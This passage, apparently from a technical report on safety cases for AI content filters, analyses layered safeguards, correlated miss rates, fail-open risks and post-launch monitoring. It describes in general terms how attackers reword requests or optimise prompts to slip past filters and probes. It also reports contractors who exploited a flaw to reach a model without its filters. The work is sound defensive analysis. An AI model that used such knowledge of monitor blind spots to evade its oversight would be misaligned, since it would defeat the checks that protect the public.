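The approach suits rules about dates, amounts and eligibility, which have a fairly clear logical form. It would help much less with a policy against writing ransomware. The rule "if the request seeks ransomware, block it" is simple, but deciding whether a particular request seeks ransomware is hard. A learned model would have to make that decision, and the logic would only apply the rule to the model's answer.

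### Rule engines for agents

Several companies sell fixed rules for AI agents that can send emails, issue refunds or change files. PolicyLayer's *What is Deterministic Enforcement?* describes checks that use no language model and give the same decision for the same input. Data443's *Deterministic Policy vs LLM-Based Filters for AI Agents* recommends running such rules in front of every action an agent takes.

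A well-built rule engine of this kind can have all four properties in the table, including predictability. Anyone can work out in advance what "refuse refunds above $500" will do to a $600 refund. But a predictable rule can still be wrong. Leena AI gives the example of a pattern that stops 16-digit numbers to protect personal data such as card numbers. American Express cards have 15 digits, so a rule that looks only for 16 digits would always miss them, and it would always block a harmless 16-digit order number. An agent could also get around the refund limit by issuing two $300 refunds, unless another rule counts them.

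These companies also overstate the contrast with learned filters. PolicyLayer says that guardrails based on language models give different answers to the same question. Many do, but work on reproducible inference shows that a developer can prevent this. Reproducible inference still doesn't give the developer a rule that people can read and apply to cases they haven't tested.

Other products put a learned model in front of the rules. Zingtree, which sells customer-service software, advertises "deterministic AI for execution" while allowing probabilistic AI to interpret language. Its first guardrail, intent detection, sorts each message into a predefined category, and human-written rules then determine what happens. Suppose a customer writes, "Cancel the second parcel, I only need one." If the classifier labels this as a request to cancel the whole order, the software will follow its rules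 correctly and cancel the whole order.

Such a product can guarantee that only approved workflows run, whatever message it receives. If the most harmful approved workflow is cancelling an order, a misunderstanding can't cause anything worse through this route. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the system chooses the right workflow. The supplier has to measure how often it chooses the wrong one on new messages, just as it would measure a filter's miss rate.

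### Where determinism earns its place

Reproducibility makes other evidence easier to gather and interpret. Gond and colleagues say that evaluation runs, safety audits and regression tests need it. Suppose an engineer updates a software library, re-runs 2,000 stored requests and finds that six verdicts have changed. If the filter is reproducible, the update caused all six changes, and the engineer can examine each one. If 0.2% of verdicts change by chance, about four would differ between two runs of an identical filter, so six changes would be very weak evidence that the update had any effect.

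Investigators can also run a harmful request that got through on the same version of the filter. If it scores 0.62 against a threshold of 0.7, the filter missed it. If it scores 0.91, the filter may not have run, someone may have changed the threshold, or the filter may have received a different text. Small rounding errors wouldn't make these two cases hard to tell apart, but a judge that writes out its reasoning may be impossible to replay without full reproducibility. Qin and colleagues note that without it, an operator can't reproduce a request independently of the load and the stored data at the time.

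Replay also depends on good records. Zingtree's *The Authoritative Guide to Deterministic AI and Guardrails for Auditable Workflows* recommends logging, for every case, the version of the rules, which rules applied, the inputs and their sources, and the version of any model. For a learned filter, the operator should also log the score, the threshold, and the hardware and software that ran the filter.

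If a filter is reproducible, the operator can check that the one in service is the one the safety case describes. The operator keeps a few hundred reference requests with their exact scores and reruns them every day. A difference in even the last digit of a score shows that something has changed, though matching scores can't rule out a change that affects only other inputs.

Gond and colleagues observed in January 2026 that operators used deterministic modes mostly for debugging and verification, probably because these modes are slower. A developer who tests in a deterministic mode but runs the service in a faster one has tested a slightly different configuration. To estimate how much the difference could matter, the developer can count the test requests that score very close to the threshold, or repeat the test in the faster mode.

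Fixed limits on tools and permissions can support much stronger claims than a reproducible filter can. If an agent's account can read a customer database but not change it, no wording of a request will let the agent delete a record through that account. The database enforces the limit without interpreting the request, so the developer doesn't need to test a sample of possible wordings. *AI agent security with policy-driven access control* (Battersby, 2026) proposes controls of this type for agents with more permissions than they should have. The safety case still has to show that the limit is set correctly and that the agent has no other route to the data.

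Such limits restrict actions but not the content of an answer. An agent with read-only access can still reveal what it reads, and a chat service whose only action is to send text has little else to restrict. To prevent harmful answers, that service still has to rely on judgements about meaning from the filter or the guarded model.

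## How much credit a filter can take among other safeguards

A chat service can combine several judgements about meaning, since the guarded model may refuse a request that the filter missed and the developer can add a second filter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls a combination of model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring "defense in depth". The usual argument for such combinations is that the safeguards' failure rates multiply. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), five safeguards that each fail 1% of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing, if their failures are independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", though chemical engineers do have a procedure for working that out.

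### Layer-of-protection analysis

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) became popular after a 2001 book from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). According to AIChE's *Overview of Conditional Modifiers*, LOPA combines the frequency of a cause, the probability that each layer of protection fails, and the severity of the consequence. Suppose a tank's cooling pump fails once in ten years, an operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and a relief valve sticks one time in a hundred. The tank would then burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, and the analyst compares this figure with the risk the company tolerates.

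Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities gives a reliable result only if each safeguard counted qualifies as a layer. AIChE's *Spotlight on Safety* requires a layer to be effective, independent and auditable. A learned filter can meet each of these conditions in some scenarios.

An effective layer prevents the consequence when it works as designed. A filter meets this condition if it blocks a request before the guarded model answers, but not if it only flags conversations for review the next day. The filter is designed to follow a policy, so it gets no credit for harms the policy leaves out.

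An independent layer shares no components with the other layers, and it doesn't depend on the event that could lead to harm. For example, a pump is no more likely to fail when the relief valve is stuck. In a chat service, that event is a person sending a harmful request, and the person may have chosen the wording because it gets past the filter. The filter can therefore be independent of the request when people ask once in plain words, but not when they keep rewording it.

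A protection layer is auditable only if someone can validate its assumed failure probability, according to The Petro Solutions' *Rules for Independent Protection Layer IPL*. For a filter, this requires test results for the deployed version and threshold. An operator who rents a filter with a hidden threshold can still measure its miss rate, but has to notice when the supplier changes the threshold. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* observes that auditability often gets no attention until someone has to carry out the audit.

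Primatech, a consultancy, warns that mistakes in crediting protection layers are common and that a safeguard may count in one scenario but not in another. A safety case should therefore credit the filter separately for each scenario. For example, the filter might get credit for blocking malware requests from ordinary users in English but none for blocking the same requests in Swahili.

### The conditional miss rate

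The filter in the invented chat service misses 5 of the 100 harmful requests that arrive each day. Suppose the developer adds a second filter that also misses 5% of harmful requests in tests. It can reduce the total only by blocking some of the five requests that the first filter misses. If it misses 5% of those five, 0.25 harmful requests get past both filters each day on average, but if it misses 60% of them, 3 do.

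Both outcomes are consistent with the second filter's overall miss rate of 5%. In the worse one, it misses three of the requests that the first filter missed and two that the first filter blocked. The quantity that determines the result is the conditional miss rate, the share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses:

share missed by both = miss rate of the first × conditional miss rate of the second.

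With a third safeguard, the developer multiplies again by the share it misses of whatever got past the first two.

The same relation can be written with ρ, the correlation between the two filters' misses. If both have the miss rate m, a formula in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reduces to

conditional miss rate = m + ρ(1 − m).

With m = 5%, a conditional miss rate of 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a conditional miss rate of 14.5%, which leaves 0.73 misses a day, almost three times as many as with independent filters.

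To measure the second filter's conditional miss rate, the developer runs both filters on the same harmful requests and counts how many of the first filter's misses the second also misses. This takes a large test set. In the earlier test of 2,000 harmful requests, the first filter missed 80, so the developer can estimate the conditional rate from only those 80. If the second filter blocks all 80, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3.7%. To support a claim that the rate is at most 10%, the second filter can miss no more than three of the 80.

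A second filter also adds false blocks. If each filter blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and they rarely block the same ones, the service refuses nearly 10,000 harmless requests a day instead of 5,000. If the second filter misses 60% of the harmful requests that the first one misses, the developer would accept almost 5,000 extra refusals to prevent two misses.

### Why filters miss the same requests

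In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several safeguards fail together. Two filters trained on the same public dataset, for example, learn the same labelling mistakes. If two teams misread an ambiguous policy clause in the same way, both their filters will pass content the clause was meant to prohibit.

A shared base model is easy to overlook because product names don't indicate it. According to *GuardReasoner* (2025), Meta built the first Llama Guard on Llama 2, and the developers of Aegis Guard built theirs on Llama Guard. *ThinkGuard* (2025) found that Aegis Guard behaves much like Llama Guard as a result. A company that bought both would gain little diversity from using a second supplier.

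A filter built from the guarded model itself is tied to it even more closely. A model that judges its own conversations can make the same mistake about a request when it answers and when it judges. A probe depends on the guarded model's activations. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested a probe that separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well (AUC 0.93) but blocked none of the prompts that attackers had optimised against it. These attacks shifted the model's activations into the range the probe treated as harmless.

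Filters can fail together even if they share nothing, because some requests are hard for any filter. Suppose 90 of the 100 daily requests are easy and each filter misses 1% of them, while 10 are hard and each filter misses 41%. Each filter's overall miss rate is 5%. If their errors are independent within each group, both filters miss

90 × 0.01² + 10 × 0.41² ≈ 1.7 requests a day,

which is nearly seven times the 0.25 that simple multiplication predicts. Using a different supplier or base model does nothing about this cause.

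### Measured overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such overlaps for safeguards that check AI agents' actions. The test had 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the safeguards should have blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in text, and four others were language models acting as judges. The last column is calculated from Yang's counts.

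| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed | Share of the judge's misses that the other also missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 49% |
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 12% |

Adding a second judge halved the misses. Adding the rules removed nearly 90% of them, even though the rules were less accurate on their own. Choosing a judge from another company helped little. A judge from a third company had about as many errors in common with the other judges as they had with each other.

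Improving one safeguard can also leave the combination no better. An extra set of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but caught nothing that had got past any three of the judges.

This is good evidence against multiplying the miss rates of language-model judges, but weaker evidence for trusting fixed rules. The team that wrote the rules also wrote the largest set of test actions and added rules when those actions exposed gaps. The rules missed 52.9% of actions in a field they did not target, and their errors overlapped considerably more with the judges' errors on another team's collection of risky code. Yang concludes only that the main test detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, not that they are independent. The test also didn't include anyone trying to defeat them.

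Similar overlap appears in tasks unrelated to safety. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine language models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. The study calculates that the nine are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a figure of about 3.5 for its ten judges, and found that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more, so better filters may also be less diverse.

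Developers who have only a separate miss rate for each layer sometimes adjust for correlation afterwards. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, multiplies bypass rates estimated from the literature and gets a combined rate of 0.045% for one kind of attack. It calls this an idealised best case and recalculates for several levels of correlation. That is more honest than multiplication alone, but a safety case needs the correlation between the actual layers.

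Even the conditional miss rate describes only requests like those in the test. An attacker can look for wordings that get past both filters, and the first safeguard may change what reaches the second. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* attacked seven safeguards together and compared the results with estimates from testing each one alone. Wherever the measurements were precise enough to tell, the estimates were too low for how often attacks succeeded. The estimated false refusal rate was also too low, at 60% when the actual rate was 83%. A claim about attackers therefore needs red-team testing of the assembled system.

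### Three architectures in TR 5469

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, describes three ways to arrange safeguards around an AI component. Developers can use one or combine them.

In a monitor-with-fallback design, a monitor watches the AI component and switches to a safe back-up when it detects a problem. The back-up uses no AI and can be as simple as turning off the power. Most filters fit this design, with the filter as the monitor and a standard refusal as the back-up. TR 5469 allows a monitor that uses AI, but the developer then has to consider how independent it is of the component it watches. Independence is hardest to argue for probes and for models that judge themselves. TR 5469 also warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. A harmful request that the filter misses may therefore score far below the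 threshold, where a second check on borderline scores won't catch it.

The response a system falls back on when the filter blocks an output also has to be safe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that an agent steering a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by refusing to act. They trained a filter that also proposes a safe alternative. A chat service can usually refuse safely, but a user who mentions suicide may need a prepared message with a crisis number.

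A supervisor with fixed limits is ordinary software that defines a safe range and lets the AI component do anything within it. The $500 cap on an agent's refunds is an example. A learned filter can't be this supervisor, because its boundary between allowed and blocked is learned, but it can work inside the supervisor's limits. TR 5469 notes that limits can be so tight that the AI component merely imitates them.

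In redundancy with voting, several models classify the same item and the system combines their results. TR 5469 recommends making the models diverse, for example by using different teams, labelling rules, training data and problem formulations. The voting rule also matters. The figures below are for three filters with the usual error rates, on the optimistic assumption that all their errors are independent.

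| Rule | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 5% | 0.5% |
| Block if at least two of three flag the item | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| Block if any of the three flags it | 0.01% | 1.5% |

When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model answered correctly. Similarly, if two of three filters miss the same kind of harmful request, a majority vote can let it through even when the third flags it. Blocking a request whenever any filter flags it avoids this, but also blocks more harmless requests.

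TR 5469 says an argument from redundancy should use verification, validation and simulation to show that the models have no common-cause failures. Showing this is implausible for filters. A developer can more realistically measure how much the failures overlap and claim only the risk reduction that remains after accounting for that overlap.

Sending a doubtful case to a person should count as a catch only if a reviewer is available and the action waits for the decision. One of Yang's judges returned "review" for 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those results count as catches and 9.8% if they do not.

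### When the filter does not run

A filter can time out, become overloaded, crash or return something unreadable. *ThinkGuard*, for example, shows Llama Guard 2 adding repeated and conflicting labels to its verdict. The surrounding software can then let the request through unchecked (failing open), or refuse it or hold it until the filter recovers (failing closed).

If the chat service fails closed, it refuses every request while the filter is down. It receives about 7,000 requests in ten minutes, so a ten-minute outage would block more harmless requests than the filter wrongly blocks in a day. Failing open lets requests through unchecked, and an attacker may be able to cause the overload that triggers it. As a compromise, the software can switch to a simpler filter, but the safety case then needs a miss rate for that filter too.

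Some requests never reach the filter because no one connected it to the route they take. Microsoft discloses in its *Content filter* documentation that the filtering system does not cover audio models such as Whisper. Anthropic's contractor chats, by contrast, went unfiltered for 11 months before the company reported it.

If a share u of harmful requests goes unchecked, then

overall miss rate = u + (1 − u) × miss rate when the filters run.

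With u = 1%, a single filter's misses rise from 5 a day to about 6. For two independent filters behind the same faulty connection, they rise from 0.25 to about 1.25. The connection is a common cause that disables both filters at once, so it accounts for a larger share of the misses as the filters improve.

Developers can support the claim that no answer leaves the service unless the filter has returned a readable "pass" for the same text much better than they can support claims about miss rates. The software has to handle only a few outcomes: pass, block, time-out, error and unreadable reply. Engineers can trigger each one by stopping the filter, delaying or corrupting its reply, or flooding the service, and then check that no unapproved answer gets out. They can also configure the guarded model to accept calls only from the software that runs the filter, and test this by trying to reach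 the model by every other route.

None of these tests depends on what a request means, so the testers don't need a representative sample of harmful wordings. The code is ordinary software, which existing functional safety standards cover. The most likely error is a route that nobody listed, such as a tool for contractors or a new audio feature. A rule that denies all connections except approved ones protects against this better than a list of routes to check.

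### Main safeguard or extra reduction

A developer can make the filter the main safeguard (usage level A1 in TR 5469) or treat it as extra risk reduction on top of limits that do not depend on learning (level C).

| | Filter as main safeguard | Filter as extra reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Central claim | The filter reduces the risk to an acceptable level | The fixed limits keep the risk acceptable without the filter |
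| Evidence about the filter | Miss rates for each scenario, red-team results, conditional miss rates wherever other layers also take credit | Evidence that the filter does not weaken the limits or create a new hazard |
| Evidence about the rest of the system | Every request reaches the filter, and the system fails closed | The limits are correct, cover every route and are strict enough |
| Effect of a filter outage | The service has to stop or switch to an equally good safeguard | The service can continue within its limits |

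Suppose software limits a refund agent to $500 per refund and 20 refunds a day. Fraudulent refunds can then cost the company at most $10,000 a day, whatever the agent or its filter does. If the company can tolerate that loss, it needs to show only that the limits work, and the filter is an extra safeguard. The developer should still test the filter, but the safety case still holds if the filter's miss rate turns out to be 20% instead of 5%.

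If the company can tolerate losing only $1,000 a day, the filter has to prevent the other $9,000 in losses and becomes a main safeguard. A 5% miss rate doesn't show that the filter can do this, because someone who finds one wording that gets past it can use that wording for all 20 refunds. Reducing the limit to two refunds a day would be easier to defend, if customers can accept it.

The second approach, relying on fixed limits, is usually stronger where it is available. In the chat service, however, a fixed limit strict enough to prevent harmful answers, such as allowing only pre-approved ones, would remove most of its usefulness. Identity checks and account bans restrict who can ask, but not what the service answers. The filter is therefore a main safeguard against malware requests, and the developer has to measure how often the guarded model answers the requests the filter misses. An agent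 that writes text and issues refunds may need both approaches in one safety case, with fixed limits on refunds and the filter as a main safeguard for the text.

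## Monitoring the filter in operation

If a filter is a main safeguard, the developer has to show that it still runs and catches enough harmful requests months after launch. This is difficult because the operator can see every request the filter blocks but has no list of the harmful requests it misses.

### Searching for misses among passed requests

In the invented chat service, about 995,000 requests a day pass the filter, and 5 of them are harmful. If reviewers read 10,000 passed requests chosen at random, they will find on average

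10,000 × 5/995,000 ≈ 0.05 misses,

or one every 20 days. At two minutes per request, a day's audit takes 333 hours, so each miss costs nearly 6,700 hours to find.

An audit that finds no missed harmful requests is weak evidence that the filter misses few. The 95% upper limit is still 3 misses per 10,000 passed requests, or about 300 a day. The filter correctly blocks 95 harmful requests a day, so it could be missing about three-quarters of all harmful requests even when the audit finds none.

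Reviewers find more misses if they concentrate on requests that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the day's five misses have the scores shown here, which the operator doesn't know.

| Score | Passed requests | Misses | Requests audited | Misses found, on average | Misses each find represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 5,000 | 3 | 5,000 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 50,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.08 | 12.5 |
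| Below 0.1 | 940,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 940 |

The reviewers still read 10,000 requests but now find about three misses a day, some 60 times as many. To estimate the total, they give more weight to finds from the bands they sampled lightly:

estimated misses = Σ 1/pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the chance that the audit would include the i-th miss they found. Over a long period the estimate averages 5 a day, which is correct. On most days it is about 3, because the reviewers find nothing below 0.4. They find a miss in the lowest band about once in two and a half years, and that day's estimate jumps to more than 940.

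The lowest band therefore remains almost unexamined. Even after a month of review that finds no misses there, the upper limit is still 94 misses a day, nearly the total number of harmful requests the service receives daily. People who try to defeat the filter also look for wordings that it scores as harmless, so their successes may be concentrated in this band.

A second classifier can help choose what to audit. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. Such classifiers can find requests that the first filter scored near zero, but not those that both classifiers score as harmless.

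Anthropic also samples unevenly when it monitors its own staff's use of its models for signs of misaligned behaviour. The blogger thezvi (2026) quotes the company's description in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One monitor covers all extended-thinking responses from the most common agent software, while others sample 25%, 5%, 0.2% or 0.02% of various kinds of traffic. An incident found only through the 0.02% sample would represent about 5,000 incidents in that traffic. Some non-coding use is not monitored at all, and weighting cannot correct for traffic that has no chance of being sampled. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it discarded most of the real problems the first stage had found, so an estimate of misses has to allow for losses at every stage of review.

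### What each signal supports

Audits are one of several sources of evidence about a filter in use.

| Signal | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of passed requests | An estimate of the live miss rate | Few finds among low scores, and reviewers can mislabel requests |
| User reports | The existence of particular misses and false blocks | People who wanted a harmful answer rarely report getting one |
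| Incident counts | A minimum for the harm that has occurred | Most misses never become known incidents |
| Shifts in the score distribution | A change in the traffic or the filter | The change may be harmless |
| Planted test items | The filter runs on this route and catches these examples | No information about new wordings |
| Bug-bounty findings | A maximum for the effort that a bypass takes | A lack of findings may mean that few people looked |

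Operators usually look for drift by monitoring shifts in the filter's scores. ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, attributes drift to training data that reflect the conditions at the time of training. In data drift, the inputs change, such as when a chat service gains many Swahili speakers. In concept drift, the correct answer changes, such as when a newly discovered software flaw makes a once harmless question dangerous. Scores may reveal data drift, but they can stay the same during concept drift.

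Daily totals are also too coarse to reveal a new bypass. The invented filter blocks about 5,095 requests a day, and that number typically varies by about 70 by chance. If a new wording gets 50 requests a day past the filter that it would otherwise have blocked, the drop in the total is too small to distinguish from this variation.

Planted items are harmful requests that the operator sends through the live system, hiding the answers from users. They reveal outages well, but if the developer has trained the filter on the same items, they show only that the filter is running.

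A bug bounty pays outsiders who report weaknesses. One confirmed bypass can disprove a claim that defeating the filter takes at least 60 hours. The operator can then search old transcripts for earlier uses of the same technique. The chance of finding a bypass depends heavily on who is looking. In thezvi's reading of the risk report, the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources are. Anthropic plans to improve its internal red team until it outperforms the participants in its bounty programs combined. Until then, the company has reason to treat a month without internal findings as weak evidence that the filter is secure.

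### Eleven months without a filter

The best-documented lapse was in Anthropic's filtering of contractors' chats. Constantin quotes the company's account from its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

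The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging. Reviewers therefore received no flagged conversations from these platforms, and they could not tell from the empty queue whether the filter was off or there was no misuse.

Anthropic could still search the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

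This is fairly good evidence that the gap did little harm, but its strength depends on Sonnet 5's own miss rate, which reviewers would have to estimate by reading a sample of the transcripts it did not flag. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but concluded that other similar problems were now more likely to exist. Its February report had not considered these platforms, and the company has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low.

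In April 2026, an outside tip exposed another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biology filters. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks.

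Other configuration errors at Anthropic lasted a long time. Filters that should have removed certain transcripts from training data did not work for several model generations, according to passages that thezvi quotes. A misconfiguration also connected models to the open internet during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one such incident, from January 2026, went undiscovered until August. The models' cyber safeguards were off during these tests, as Anthropic says is standard practice, so this was not a filter failure.

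Detecting that a filter is switched off should be much easier than finding what a working filter misses. On the contractor platforms, comparing the service's logs with the filter's would have shown about 400,000 unfiltered exchanges a day. The operator has to subtract approved exemptions from this count, since Anthropic gives some users unfiltered access.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), SPIs link the safety case to operational data so that developers can detect safety measures that may not be working.

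The blog post *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measured value with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument. A camera's 1% miss rate is not an SPI by itself, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the car's other sensors. Some violations are visible only in data from the whole fleet. If the case allows one incident per 100 million kilometres, the developer can't judge a single incident without knowing the total distance the fleet has driven.

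An SPI therefore tests the safety case as well as the product, and it can reveal a false assumption before anyone is hurt. Three indicators for the invented filter could be:

| Claim | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Every request reaches the filter | The system answers a planted request on any route, and the log contains no filter score for it | Close the route, restore the filter and search all transcripts since the last successful check |
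| The filter misses at most 5% of harmful requests | Over 30 days, misses found by reading every passed request that scored 0.4 or more exceed 5% of all harmful requests found | Withdraw the claim, lower the threshold and run a new test |
| Skilled testers need at least 60 hours to get all ten malware requests answered | A confirmed bounty report or public guide shows how to do it in less | Withdraw the claim, fix the weakness, search for earlier uses and repeat the red-team test |

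For the second indicator, reviewers also have to read the blocked requests. In a normal month they would confirm 2,850 correct blocks and find about 90 misses, or 3.1% of the harmful requests found. The trigger is more than 150 misses, which would put the rate above 5%. The indicator leaves out misses that scored under 0.4. Including them could only raise the rate, so a result above 5% shows that the filter exceeded the limit that month. A result below 5% is much weaker evidence that the filter stayed within the limit, because the missing cases could have pushed the true rate over it.

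Each action also needs a deadline, like the one-month response rule in the misuse case by Clymer and colleagues. Current commitments are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends one framework's commitment that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", but calls for more detail on what would make an update necessary. OpenAI similarly promises to reassess its safeguards if new evidence emerges. A developer that specifies its triggers in advance has less room to dismiss bad news later.

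### Which tests to repeat after a change

An indicator may take weeks to reflect a change, but developers know immediately about changes they make themselves. The tests they need to repeat depend on what they changed.

| Change | Evidence it undermines | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New guarded model | Red-team results for the whole system, how often the model answers requests the filter misses, output filters' error rates, and all results for probes | Red-team the new combination, grade its answers to known misses and retest output filters. Retrain probes before testing them. |
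| Retrained filter | Error rates in every language and category, red-team results, overlap with other filters, and proofs about the old parameters | All of these, using fresh requests |
| Edited policy | Labels in the affected categories and the error rates based on them | Relabel those categories and recalculate both error rates |
| Higher threshold | Miss rates and red-team results | Recalculate miss rates from stored scores and repeat the red-team test |
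| Lower threshold | False-block rates | Recalculate them from stored scores |

Lowering the threshold can't add misses, so an earlier upper limit on the miss rate still holds. Developers should recalculate error rates on requests they didn't use to choose the new threshold. An input filter's test results also still apply when the model it guards changes, because the filter gives the same requests the same scores. But a more capable model may attract different requests, so developers still have to check whether the test set resembles live traffic.

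Retraining undermines the most evidence. TR 5469 says that training data added to reduce one risk can also affect how the model handles others, and that developers can't test each influence separately. Retraining the filter to fix a malware bypass might therefore make it worse at recognising fraud in Swahili. TR 5469 also warns that continuously improving a model undermines earlier verification, because the model's behaviour moves away from what the developers tested.

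This makes it hard to fix weaknesses quickly while keeping the evidence current. A developer who patches a filter every week can never complete a month-long red-team test of the version in service. One workable compromise is to release urgent patches after a short set of tests, run the full tests on a fixed schedule, and record the remaining doubt as a defeater until those tests are complete. Anthropic's first safeguards under its own standard needed an arrangement like this because Anthropic expected them to be imperfect and hoped to "rapidly learn, iterate, and debug" them.

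Operators who rent a filter or a guarded model may not know that the supplier has changed it. Sending the same reference requests every day can reveal some of these changes, and a contract can require the supplier to announce them.

### Dynamic safety cases

People can easily overlook a claim that a change has undermined, especially in a case with hundreds of them. In December 2024, Carlan and co-authors proposed a "dynamic safety case management system", which combines SPIs with arguments in a form that software can check for consistency. When an indicator crosses its threshold or a component changes, the system helps developers find and revise the affected claims. If the chat service replaced version 3 of its filter with version 4, such a system could mark the 5% claim as unsupported, along with every claim that relies on it.

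*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by describing three linked tools: a builder that updates the safety case after each round of testing, a validator for government bodies or accredited reviewers, and a registry of approved versions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also extends it, arguing that developers have to consider safety throughout a system's life, not only at deployment.

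Zhao describes the most detailed mechanism in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*. Each piece of evidence becomes a record with six parts: the property, a description, the metric, its value, the context, and a link to the test logs with a cryptographic hash of the exact file tested. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, so a retrained filter would no longer match its old evidence. Rules determine which results carry over when developers modify or combine components. An automatic gate blocks any release that lacks the required results. A prototype did this in a case study of a system that retrieves documents to answer questions.

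This would prevent a developer from releasing version 4 on version 3's test results. The rules can still be wrong. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 form a voting pair, and a cautious rule gives the pair the lower score. For filters, using the lower score is cautious only under some voting rules. If one filter catches 80% of harmful requests and another catches 60%, a system that blocks only the requests both filters flag could catch as little as 40%.

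A matching hash also can't show that the test was adequate or that live traffic still resembles the test data. Anthropic's contractor chats went unfiltered, which required no change to the filter's file. A dynamic safety case would have revealed that gap only if someone had included the contractor platforms in it and connected an indicator to them.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Functional safety engineers sometimes accept a component as "proven in use" because it has worked for a long time without dangerous failures. TR 5469 likewise suggests using an AI system's incident statistics as continuing evidence of safety. This makes sense for a car, since someone will usually notice a collision, but a harmful answer from a chat service may be known only to the person who asked for it, so the service's incident statistics may not include it.

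Suppose the invented service has operated for a year without a known incident. It received N = 36,500 harmful requests. If a share q of misses comes to the operator's attention, then the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about

3/(N × q).

If the operator learns of every miss, the limit is 0.008%. If it learns of one miss in 1,000, the limit is 8%, and if it learns of one in 10,000, the limit is 82%. The same clean record can therefore support a very strong claim or almost none, depending on the fraction of misses the operator learns of, which nobody knows. That fraction is probably lowest for the most serious misuse, because the people responsible have the most reason to hide it.

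Even a complete record would cover only the attacks that people had tried so far. A filter, unlike a relay, faces opponents who study it over time, and once someone publishes a bypass, the previous year's success is of little use in predicting the next day. The record also applies only to a particular version, so a filter that its developer retrains every month has at most a month of relevant history. TR 5469 adds that people can become less aware of a technology's risks as it matures, so a long quiet period may also lead the operator to monitor less.

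Operating experience is better evidence about false blocks. The operator can review every blocked request, and users have a reason to complain when the filter blocks their harmless requests.

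## From filter evidence to a claim about harm

People who decide whether to release an AI system need to know how much harm it is likely to cause, but evidence about a filter comes as miss rates, hours of testing and counts of bypasses. In a safety case for a hypothetical developer, Clymer and colleagues use the testers' effort curves to estimate the damage that an AI assistant would add each year.

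### The claims and what supports them

The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the expected harm from a class of risks above a limit T. Harm could be measured in deaths or dollars of damage a year. A company whose safety policy uses levels such as "high" must first convert the relevant level into a number. Tests have already shown that the model could help a malicious user if it had no safeguards, so the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

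The developer argues that the assistant could push the risk above the threshold T only by helping novices along one pathway, such as writing a computer virus, and that the safeguards keep the risk from this pathway below T. It also has to argue that the safeguards will stay in place. The safeguards include input and output filters, refusal training, identity checks, account bans and a bounty for finding bypasses. The developer also retrains the filters and the model every 24 hours on any bypasses it has found.

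The table lists the main supporting claims, with the evidence that Clymer and colleagues offer and what each claim mostly rests on.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Mostly rests on |
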